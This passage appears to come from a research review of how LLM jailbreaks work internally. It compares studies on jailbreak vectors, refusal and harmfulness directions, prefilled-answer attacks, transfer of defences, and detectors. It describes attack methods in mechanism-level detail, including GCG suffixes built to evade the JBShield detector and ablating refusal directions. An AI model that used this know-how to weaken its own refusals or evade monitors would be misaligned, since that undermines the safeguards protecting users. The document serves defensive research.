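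The test used only prompts that had succeeded before the intervention. Subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate to between 0% and 5% on six of the models, and to 14% on Llama 3.2 3B. With a random vector of the same length, 57% to 85% of prompts still succeeded. Even subtracting the vector from GCG's gibberish suffixes blocked every tested prompt on both Vicuna models and Qwen, including role-plays in ordinary English.

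Some vectors transferred less well. With a vector from an attack that asks for an encyclopedia article, 13% of prompts still succeeded on Vicuna 13B overall, but the rate was 35% each for a role-play with an amoral chatbot and an attack that forbids long words. On MPT, 55% of the prompts that forbid long words still succeeded with a vector from a similar encyclopedia attack.

Vectors also blocked their own type of attack slightly better than other types. Across both Vicuna models and MPT, about 0.4% of prompts still succeeded when the vector came from the same attack type, compared with 3.4% when it came from another type (pooled from the published pairwise tables). Almost all the attacks failed in both cases, so the results show little about which attacks are most alike. Weaker steering might leave enough successes to show a pattern.

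A blocked attack can also mean that the intervention broke the model. On Vicuna 13B, the random vector stopped every prompt that hid the request among unrelated tasks, but only because the model wrote just a line break. Jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal, which is more convincing. However, subtracting them lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 points. The drop was at most 2.8 points on Vicuna and MPT and 5 on the Llama models.

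Adding the vectors to plain requests had the opposite effect, weakening refusal without any jailbreak prompt. On Vicuna 13B, this produced success rates of 34–83%, compared with 3% for a random vector.

The effect also depended on the layer. On Qwen, subtracting jailbreak vectors at layer 4 left 63–74% of prompts successful, close to the 77% for a random vector. At layers 15 and 25, most jailbreak vectors left fewer than 15% successful. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that attacks form separate clusters in an early layer and move closer together later. However, steering in early layers often works poorly for other behaviours too, so the result does not show that the attacks begin differently.

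### Do jailbreaks weaken the signal of harm?

Ball and colleagues propose that jailbreaks make the model represent a request as less harmful. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, then calculated a harmfulness vector from the difference in activations between the two sets. In the similarity comparison, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly opposite to the harmfulness vector on every model except MPT.

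Activations at the end of the instruction were also less aligned with the harmfulness vector when the request included a successful jailbreak, though the reduction was much smaller on MPT. Larger reductions did not mean more successful attacks. On Qwen, an "evil confidant" role-play succeeded on about 96% of requests with a relatively small reduction, whereas attacks that hid the request among poems or unrelated tasks produced larger reductions but lower success rates. The analysis covered only successful prompts, so it does not show whether failed attempts produce smaller reductions.

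A more direct test was to remove the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector before subtracting the vector. This barely changed how similar the vectors were to each other, but on most models it made them much worse at blocking attacks.

| Model | Still successful with jailbreak vectors | With harmfulness removed from those vectors | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
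| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The 18.8% for Llama 3 8B is calculated from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table gives 35.4%, apparently copied from Llama 3.2 3B.

On most models, then, much of the blocking depended on the harmfulness direction. The blocking that remained after the removal varied greatly between attacks. On Qwen, the vector from the attack that forbids long words still left only 3% of prompts successful, but one from an encyclopedia attack left 85%, more than the random vector did. The 3% result could mean that attacks share something besides a weaker signal of harm. It could also mean that one direction captures only part of that signal, a limitation that Ball and colleagues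 acknowledge.

MPT might be an exception because its harmfulness vector was poor. The researchers checked their vectors by adding them to harmless questions to see whether the models would refuse. In the printed example for MPT, the model still answers, giving advice on peaceful ways to promote social change. If the vector did not capture harm well, removing it would make little difference.

It is also unclear whether the vector measures harm or refusal. Ball and colleagues calculated it in nearly the same way as Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction, and validated it by showing that it could cause refusal. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2024 version of Ball and colleagues' study among work that assumes the refusal direction encodes harmfulness. The results may therefore show only that jailbreaks weaken refusal, which is close to the definition of a successful jailbreak.

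### Evidence from model components and detectors

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model behind these changes. They tested five models against seven attack strategies, which covered optimised suffixes, evolved prompts, fixed templates, rule-based rewriting and prompts refined by other models.

They first trained probes at each layer to distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones. Next they translated a probe's direction into words, which gave one set associated with agreement and another with refusal. They then measured how much each attention head and each MLP, the other main component of a layer, pushed the model towards either set.

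He et al. report that jailbreak prompts moved activations towards the region occupied by safe prompts. The prompts also strengthened components that favour agreement and weakened those that favour refusal. The study reports a strong correlation between these two changes across attacks and models, and traces them to a small set of components in deeper layers.

Some correlation is expected, however, because the two measurements are not independent. A layer's activation is the sum of what the components have added to it so far, and the important components were identified using words derived from the probe. If those components push less towards refusal, the probe will tend to rate the prompt as safer. The consistency across seven attacks is more informative, but attacks with different causes could converge in the components of deeper layers.

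Detectors provide another kind of evidence. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examines JBShield, a defence that looks for two signals in a model's activations. The "toxic" signal comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The "jailbreak" signal comes from comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests, much like a jailbreak vector. JBShield calculates a separate jailbreak direction for each attack family, so it does not rely on all attacks sharing one.

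JBShield flags a prompt only if the toxic signal and the jailbreak signal both exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported that adaptive GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar designed suffixes to weaken both refusal and the toxic signal, and their attack's success rate averaged 46.2% across five settings. The jailbreak signal still exceeded its threshold on every one of these suffixes, but the toxic signal almost never did, so JBShield let nearly all the prompts through.

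An earlier version of their attack targeted only the refusal direction. In its main test, the toxic signal stayed above its threshold for 92.8% of the suffixes. This suggests that an attack can target refusal without removing the toxic signal, even though researchers calculate both directions by comparing harmful and harmless requests.

Derya and Sunar then built a new detector that measures how closely a prompt's activations align with refusal directions at several layers and token positions, giving a profile of 15 numbers. The detector calculates how far this profile is from those of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, allowing for how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. The median distance was 7.1 for the adaptive suffixes and 2.7 for both kinds of ordinary prompt.

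The detector distinguished the adaptive suffixes from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen attack prompt had a 99% chance of being scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. When attackers knew how the detector worked, their best success rate was 7%, using 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar report that the detector also works well on other types of jailbreak.

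Detecting several attacks this way does not show that they work alike, because profiles that are unusual in opposite ways could be equally far from those of ordinary prompts. The adaptive prompts were also far from harmless prompts, which complicates the idea that jailbreaks simply make harmful requests look harmless to the model.

### Does transfer show a shared cause?

The argument for a shared mechanism has three premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

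1. Different attacks produce similar jailbreak vectors.
2. Subtracting one attack's vector blocks other attacks.
3. A vector can block an attack only if it captures what made that attack work.

If all three were true, different attacks would probably share a mechanism. The first has some support, although the common starting point may inflate the similarities. The second has strong support for the attacks and models Ball and colleagues tested. The third is doubtful, because anything that strengthens refusal enough could block attacks with unrelated causes.

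Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 10. A role-play lowers the signal to 3 by making refusal seem out of character, so its vector includes a change of −7 in that signal. A cipher lowers the signal to 2 by hiding the harm. Subtracting the role-play's vector from the model's activations on the cipher prompt raises the signal from 2 to 9, so the model refuses, even though the vector contains nothing about ciphers.

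There is evidence that this happens in real models. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment from *Representation Engineering* in which amplifying a model's representation of harmfulness increased refusal even when the prompts contained jailbreaks. Blocking an attack therefore does not require a vector derived from another attack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering with its 11 distinct refusal directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, so similar effects on behaviour do not establish that two vectors represent the same thing.

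Several controls could help distinguish a shared cause from a shared final step:

| Control | What it tests | Did Ball and colleagues use it to study blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Whether any disturbance of that size blocks attacks | Yes, with one random vector |
| Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | Whether blocking depends on the harmfulness signal | Yes |
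| General refusal or harmfulness vector, calculated without jailbreaks | Whether strengthening refusal blocks attacks equally well | No |
| Harmless requests inside the same jailbreak prompts | Whether the vector makes the model refuse everything | No |
| Weaker steering | Whether a vector blocks similar attacks before dissimilar ones | No |

The random vector makes it unlikely that disruption alone explains the results, but it cannot rule out a general increase in refusal. A general refusal vector would be a much better comparison. Ball et al. had used their harmfulness vector to make models refuse harmless questions, so it was a suitable candidate, but they did not test whether it blocked jailbreaks. He et al. did not use their correlations to compare these explanations, and Derya and Sunar set out to test a defence instead.

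The existing results fit a shared final step at least as well as a shared cause. If a general refusal vector blocked every attack as well as the jailbreak vectors did, with no more refusals of harmless requests, the transfer of jailbreak vectors between attacks would be evidence only of a shared final step. There would be better evidence that role-plays share a cause if a vector from one role-play blocked others at a strength where the general vector failed, and left ciphers working. Even without a shared cause, a defence that strengthened the final step might stop several kinds of attack, provided it did not make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

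## Evidence that different attacks work through different mechanisms

If attacks share only a final step, they should differ somewhere earlier in the model's computation. Several studies report such differences, though some of their results have simpler explanations.

### Predicting success on an unseen attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on some attacks could predict when another would succeed. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and added the plain requests, for a total of 10,800 prompts. Many of the attacks, including prefix injection, role-plays and encodings, came from Wei and colleagues. They ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

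For each model, the researchers trained probes to predict success from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They used linear probes and MLP probes, which are small neural networks, here with eight hidden units, that can learn patterns no single direction captures. They also tried a small transformer. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures.

In the main test, the researchers held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, trained a probe on the remaining data, and tested it on the held-out attack.

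| Model | Overall ASR | Linear probe, known attacks | Linear probe, unseen attack | MLP probe, known attacks | MLP probe, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% |

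The figures for unseen attacks are averages, and accuracy on individual attacks often fell below the 50% expected from guessing, except for Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety training. They conclude that different attacks exploit non-overlapping features of prompts.

### Other reasons for a probe to fail

A probe may learn what an attack looks like instead of why it works. Suppose a role-play succeeds on 90% of requests and a cipher on 10%. A probe that recognises each attack and predicts its usual result will be right 90% of the time, but this won't help it predict the results of a third attack. Success rates in this study varied just as widely, from almost zero to over 90% on Ministral. Testing whether a probe can separate successes from failures within a single attack would show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising the attack.

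Differences in success rate also make accuracy on an unseen attack hard to interpret. The training data were balanced, but most of the held-out sets contained all 300 prompts for an attack, regardless of how often the attack succeeded. On Llama 3.2, the most successful attack had a success rate of only 14%.

Suppose an unseen attack succeeds on 30 of 300 prompts, and a probe gives every success a higher score than every failure. If the attack's unfamiliar style raises all the scores, the probe might predict success on 240 prompts. It would be right about the 30 successes and 60 of the failures, an accuracy of 30%, despite ranking the prompts perfectly. A useless probe that always predicted failure would be 90% accurate. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would be 1 for the first probe and 0.5 for the second.

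Ministral's better results may have similarly mundane causes. Far more attacks succeeded on Ministral than on Gemma, so its probes had about five times as much data, judging by the sizes of the test sets. The strongest attacks on Ministral also worked on most requests, so a probe that tended to predict success would score well.

Noisy labels are a less convincing explanation for the drop in accuracy on new attacks, because they should also lower accuracy on known ones. Unfamiliar requests cannot explain the drop, since the same 300 requests appeared in the training data with other attacks. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect. Their results are a good reason not to trust a simple detector on new attacks, but only weak evidence that the attacks work differently.

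### Changing behaviour with the probes

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had found anything that affects behaviour by using them to alter activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. They added or subtracted a linear probe's direction. With an MLP probe, they repeatedly adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction moved towards success or failure. They chose settings that barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

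Without intervention, the models complied with 21% of requests on average. The MLP probes raised this to 41% or lowered it to 5%, while the linear probes raised it to 28% or lowered it to 15%. The effect was small on Qwen, where the MLP probe raised compliance from 14% to 20% or lowered it to 12%.

The advantage of the MLP probes clearly depends on the set-up, though Kirch and colleagues take it as evidence that jailbreak features are nonlinear. It appeared when the probes used activations averaged over all layers. When the researchers trained probes on a middle layer alone, the linear probes raised compliance to 33% or lowered it to 13%, compared with 22% and 16% for the MLP probes. That experiment did not control for damage to general knowledge, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

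The interventions also provide little evidence on whether attacks work through different mechanisms, because each probe was trained on many attacks together and the test requests contained no attack. A more informative experiment would be to train one probe only on role-plays and another only on ciphers, then check whether each could block the other type of attack.

### Refusal as a cone of directions

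Even if every successful jailbreak weakens refusal, a model may have several internal signals that an attack could weaken. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Arditi and colleagues had calculated a refusal direction from average activations. Wollschläger's team instead started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

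They then searched for whole regions in which every direction met these conditions. Such a region is a cone, made up of all directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the λ's are zero or positive but not all zero. With two b's, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers excluded negative λ's because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal.

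Every model tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested whether different directions from a cone made the model comply with different requests. Removing several directions in turn and keeping the best result for each request made the model comply with more requests than removing one direction and resampling the answer the same number of times. This advantage held only for small numbers of attempts; with more attempts, luck in sampling mattered more.

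Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the researchers removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the original one, the original also became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, u) = cos(x′, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x″, v).

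Here x is the normal activation, x′ is the activation after removing v throughout the model, and x″ is the activation after removing u. In other words, removing either direction does not change how strongly the other appears.

The search found several directions that nearly met this condition. Removing any one of them weakened refusal more than removing a random direction did, though directions found later had less effect. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together jailbroke the model on more requests than removing the original refusal direction did.

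Prompts can suppress at least one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes that did so, and these succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. However, they designed the search to target that direction, and did not test whether role-plays, ciphers and persuasion naturally suppress different ones.

Two directions can also meet the independence condition and still influence the same later decision. The researchers trained all the directions to produce the same example answers and refusals, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the directions could be. The cones show that attacks could weaken refusal in different ways, but not that existing attacks do so.

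### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues compared attacks more directly by measuring recognition of harm and refusal separately. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request and mark where the answer should start. At the last token of the request, the activations of harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model refused them. At the last formatting token, activations grouped mainly by whether the model refused the prompt. Omitting the formatting tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

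The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the formatting. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions represented different concepts. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

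To see how attacks affect the model's recognition of harm, they built a detector that checks whether a prompt's activations at the end of the request are closer to those of typical harmful or harmless requests. The table shows the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the detector still classified as harmful.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Fixed templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
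| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

In the two Llama models, suffixes and templates seem to weaken refusal but leave recognition of harm mostly intact, whereas persuasion often weakens recognition too. Qwen2 fits this pattern only partly, because templates hid harm from the detector more often than persuasion did. The weakness an attack exploits may therefore depend on the model.

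These percentages also depend on the detector's threshold between harmful and harmless, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold they chose may not match the model's own boundary. Ball and colleagues found that many jailbreaks lower the signal of harm, but a lower signal can still be on the harmful side of that boundary. Persuasive rewriting might also make some requests actually milder, in which case the detector's lower harm scores would be partly correct.

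Attacks within one family may also work through different mechanisms. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 non-English languages. It also tested transliteration, which writes a translated request in a different alphabet, and code-switching, which translates only the words that make the request harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary Hindi translations succeeded on 15% of requests and transliterated ones on 99%. On Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary Yoruba translations succeeded on 75% and transliterated ones on none.

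Ifebi and colleagues attribute these patterns to three different failures. They argue that translation often leaves a usable sign of harm that is too weakly connected to refusal, transliteration destroys that sign, and code-switching disrupts the model's identification of the language. The contrasts between languages are striking, but the study counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal as a success, even if the model had misunderstood the request. The researchers also looked for signs of harm at the last formatting token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly signs of refusal, so their measurements may not separate harm from refusal as cleanly as the explanation requires.

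### Prefilled answers

Some systems let users prefill the model's answer by writing its first words. An attacker can use this to supply an opening that agrees to the request and let the model continue. In prefix injection, the attacker only asks the model to start with such an opening.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this attack mostly on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the attack lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the prompt still rated these requests as strongly harmful. The attack could not have changed this rating, because it adds words after that token, and the activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones.

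For the same reason, a jailbreak vector measured before the answer begins, like those of Ball and colleagues, would be exactly zero for prefilling. So a change that other attacks share at that point cannot explain why prefilling works.

Kwon traced the attack's effect to the early part of the answer by restoring the harm signal at different points. Restoring it over the first half of a short answer brought the refusal rate back to 42%, the same as restoring it over the whole answer. When the signal was restored over the second half, the refusal rate was only 6%, even at double strength.

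Another experiment tested how the prefilled opening keeps influencing the answer. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the prefilled words raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt instead gave a rate of about 1%.

The most informative comparison used a version of the model without safety training. Blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control left them at 64%. The harmful continuations therefore depended heavily on the opening, even though this model had no trained refusal for it to suppress. Kwon concludes that the attack relies mainly on language models' general tendency to continue text as it began. A similar result on a 7-billion-parameter model supports this conclusion.

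Even so, strengthening refusal can stop the attack. Kwon measured the difference in activations between answers where the model refused and answers where it continued from the agreeable opening. Adding that difference early in the answer restored refusal on 74% of new requests, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. An intervention can therefore block an attack even when the attack doesn't change how the model interprets the request.

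The evidence comes from one independent researcher and mostly small models, and refusals were identified by searching for stock phrases. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. That claim relied on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between two directions, but the refusal direction partly reflected alarming words in harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues report a similarly low value on Llama 2, so their test using a question about whether a request could cause harm is better evidence for a separation than the low similarity.

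### Attacks on a model with several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found evidence of both shared and distinct effects. They tested six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, handwritten templates, persuasion and FlipAttack. On ordinary models, all six reduced activation along the usual refusal direction on harmful requests, by up to 83%, which is consistent with different attacks sharing a final step.

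They then trained models to refuse without relying on a single direction. In each round, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with all those from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. They also trained it to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful requests. GCG weakened all five by 10–15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR weakened two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%.

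These patterns suggest that GCG affects the model differently from AutoDAN and PAIR. But these attacks succeeded on at most 1.5% of requests after the training, so the measurements mostly come from failed attempts. AutoDAN and PAIR also change much more of the prompt than a GCG suffix does, and such large changes might weaken several directions without targeting any of them.

Coalson and Hong conclude that the model keeps refusing because some of the trained directions always remain active. Yet removing all ten directions raised its ASR on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. The model must therefore also refuse in some way that these directions do not capture. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training may have produced nonlinear mechanisms. How the attacks differ on the five active directions may have little to do with why they failed.

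### Reconciling distinct mechanisms with similar jailbreak vectors

These differences are compatible with the similar jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues found. At least three explanations fit both results, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Different causes lead to one final step | Attacks that look different at the end of the request look more alike just before the answer. A general refusal vector blocks them all, but restoring recognition of harm without directly strengthening refusal helps more against persuasion than against suffixes. |
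| Linear averages hide differences | Attacks with similar average vectors change activations differently on individual requests. Nonlinear probes find differences that linear ones miss. |
| The studies used different models and attacks | The disagreement shrinks when researchers apply the same methods to the same models, attacks and requests. |

The evidence most directly supports a shared final step. On the Llama models, persuasion often weakened recognition of harm while suffixes mostly left it intact, but both led the models to comply. All six attacks that Coalson and Hong tested weakened the usual refusal direction. Prefilled answers leave every activation on the prompt unchanged, so they fit this explanation only if the final step can occur after the answer has begun.

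Averages can hide differences between attacks even when every change lies along the same direction. Suppose one attack lowers a refusal signal by 4 points on every request, while another lowers it by 8 points on half of them and leaves the rest unchanged. Their average vectors would be identical, but the attacks could succeed on different requests. Nonlinear differences would be even harder to see. If an attack worked only when two internal signals were both high or both low, each signal's average could be the same for successes and failures.

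The probe study offers little support for a large nonlinear effect, because linear and MLP probes were almost equally accurate on known attacks. But the MLP probe had only eight hidden units, so it might have missed a complicated pattern. Comparing attacks request by request would be a more direct test, and researchers who saved the activations they averaged to get their vectors could do it without rerunning the attacks.

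The choice of attacks probably explains less of the disagreement between Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues than their different models and questions do, since both drew heavily on Wei and colleagues' collection of attacks. Ball and colleagues tested whether a vector from one attack could block another, which may require only that the vector strengthens refusal. Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict which prompts from an unseen attack would succeed, so the probe also had to work on an attack with an unfamiliar style and success rate. Even if the attacks shared a cause, a vector could block an unseen attack on the same model where a probe failed to predict which of its prompts would succeed.

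## Whether protection against known attacks carries over to new ones

A defender can test for overlap without knowing how any attack works, by training a model or detector to resist some attack families and measuring how much better it resists a family left out of training. If training against role-play attacks also protects against persuasion, it may have fixed a weakness that both exploit. But the model may only have learned to refuse more often, which would also help it resist attacks it has never seen.

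### The transfer matrix

The results of such tests fit in a transfer matrix, with a row for each family used in training and a column for each family tested. Each cell gives the protection gained:

protection = (ASR before training − ASR after training) ÷ ASR before training.

The figures below are invented. The bottom row is a control, in which the model learned only to refuse plain harmful requests.

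| Trained on | Tested on role-play | Tested on persuasion | Tested on ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Persuasion | 55% | 85% | 10% |
| Ciphers | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| Plain requests | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Training a model on role-play attacks prevents 60% of the persuasion attacks that would otherwise succeed. Training on persuasion itself prevents 85%, and training on plain requests prevents 10%. Role-play training therefore provides (60 − 10) ÷ (85 − 10), or two thirds, of the extra protection that direct training gives. Cipher training adds almost no protection against role-play or persuasion. Protection need not carry over equally in both directions, because training on a varied family of attacks may protect against a narrow one but not the reverse.

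High values throughout a matrix of attack families would be harder to interpret. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a related matrix for seven defences. It was made by searching for prompts that beat each defence and then trying those prompts on all seven. The defence being tested explained 97.7% of the variance in success rates, and the search that produced the prompts explained 0.7%. Such a matrix mostly reflects how strong each defence is, though it can look like evidence that attacks transfer. In a matrix of attack families, the informative cells are those that are high relative to the rest of both their row and their column.

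Many studies train a defence on several attack families and test it on the rest. This makes the defence more likely to succeed, but it does not show which family provided the protection.

### Describing new attacks with old skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that new jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills", or reusable tactics, from earlier attacks. For example, the persuasion attack PAP and the later AutoDAN-Turbo both disguise requests as academic work.

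The researchers took attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline identified 16,901 skills in the attacks' jailbreak prompts. Many of these were near-duplicates or mixtures of others, so the researchers used sparse dictionary learning to compress them into about 397 basic skills, called primitives. A language model then wrote a readable description of each primitive.

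Dictionary learning works on vectors, so each skill must first become a list of numbers, x. In its standard form, the method looks for dictionary vectors d₁ to d_K, and for weights w₁ to w_K for each skill, that minimise

|x − (w₁d₁ + … + w_Kd_K)|² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_K|).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the skill. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so each skill uses only a few primitives. A larger λ gives sparser reconstructions with larger errors.

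Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024, then tested it by using it to reconstruct skills from later attacks. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, reconstructing each later skill took only about five to seven primitives on average. The quality of the explanations rose as the dictionary drew on more attacks, then levelled off. The researchers interpret this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

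### Are new attacks mostly recombinations?

The cutoff is a useful control because it stops a later attack from contributing its own skills to the dictionary. The small number of primitives per skill only partly addresses the objection that a large dictionary can describe almost anything, since there are about 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, even before assigning weights.

A stronger control would be a dictionary of the same size built from harmless prompts. General writing techniques, such as setting a scene or citing an authority, appear in both harmless and harmful prompts. If that dictionary reconstructed the later skills almost as well, the result would be weak evidence of anything specific to jailbreaks.

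Automated skill descriptions could also exaggerate the similarity. A language model may describe an unfamiliar tactic in familiar terms, and dictionary learning cannot recover a difference that the description left out. The cutoff doesn't solve this problem, because it only separates attacks by date.

The cutoff also doesn't hold out whole families, so some of the later attacks probably closely resemble attacks in the dictionary. This matters less to a defender, who will also face attacks similar to known ones. But a dictionary of skills from academic papers may describe other collections less well, such as the cipher-heavy one that Zhu and colleagues took mostly from experienced testers.

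Optimised suffixes are the hardest case. The description "adds an apparently meaningless string" fits both a suffix that works and a random one that doesn't, but Arditi and colleagues found that the two had very different effects on a model's activations. Reconstructing the description would therefore not explain the attack.

Some of the same researchers have since raised a related objection. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) argues that skills described in text may not match how a model represents them. The researchers recorded activations in Mistral-7B for 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, and found that prompts from different families overlapped substantially in a two-dimensional plot. This overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because two dimensions leave out much of the variation, and the researchers needed 25 to keep 73% of it.

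They then trained the model on prompts chosen to be far apart in those 25 dimensions, and compared this with training on randomly chosen prompts. With 100 attack prompts in the training data, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 test jailbreaks when the prompts were spread out and 461 when they were random. Spreading out the prompts gave more refusals in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 37. Doubling the number of randomly chosen prompts from 50 to 100 had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 461.

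### Training on combinations of skills

Dabas and colleagues developed Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) to use descriptions of attacks to help stop them. ASCoT rewrites a harmful request by combining several primitives, such as a demand for computer code and a story about someone in authority, and trains the model on many such combinations.

Dabas and colleagues report that ASCoT substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) low. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B with ASCoT, and report that an open model trained this way resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

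This is better evidence of overlap than the reconstructions, because it measures what the model does. The paper also reports that covering more skills mattered, not just adding more training examples, and that combining more skills in each example helped against complex attacks. These comparisons address the possibility that ASCoT works only because it uses more data.

Training on harmful requests in many disguises might simply make a model better at recognising harm, which would help against attacks that share no skills with the training set. Researchers could test this by removing every primitive related to, say, impersonation and repeating the training. If resistance to impersonation attacks fell while resistance to other attacks stayed the same, the protection would depend on the specific skill.

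### Other tests with held-out attacks

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, also found that protection carried over to new attacks. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on about 2,000 examples, each pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The training and test sets shared no attack styles or harmful topics. The training reduced attack success rates by 10–30%, and the attack style that worked best against the trained models succeeded about 5% of the time.

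However, some of the test styles belong to the same families as the training styles. The training set included versions of ReNeLLM that nest the request in LaTeX or Python, and the test set included a version that uses a teacher. Similarly, DeepInception was in the training set and DAN was in the test set, and both rely on fiction. The study is good evidence that protection carries over to new variants of known families, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new families.

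Detectors have failed more clearly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a detector that its developers kept retraining as new jailbreaks appeared, and found that it generalised poorly to GCG and AutoDAN suffixes it had not been trained on. A separate monitor, designed to isolate the adversarial part of a prompt, caught four times as many of these attacks but missed some when part of the prompt was nonsensical.

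Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on model activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and ordinary text. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, AUROC exceeded 0.99 on all four models. It fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing.

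Some of the failures were not due to differences between attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught only 42.8% of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, although its training data included plain harmful requests from another collection. Results also varied by model. The probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B.

The probes had probably learned to recognise datasets as well as attacks. Another classifier using the same kind of activations could identify a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy. The detector also flagged 17.4% of harmless Enron emails when it had seen none in training, but only 0.8% when it had trained on others from the same collection. As with Kirch and colleagues' probes on unseen attacks, a failure to carry over may reflect the detector more than the attacks.

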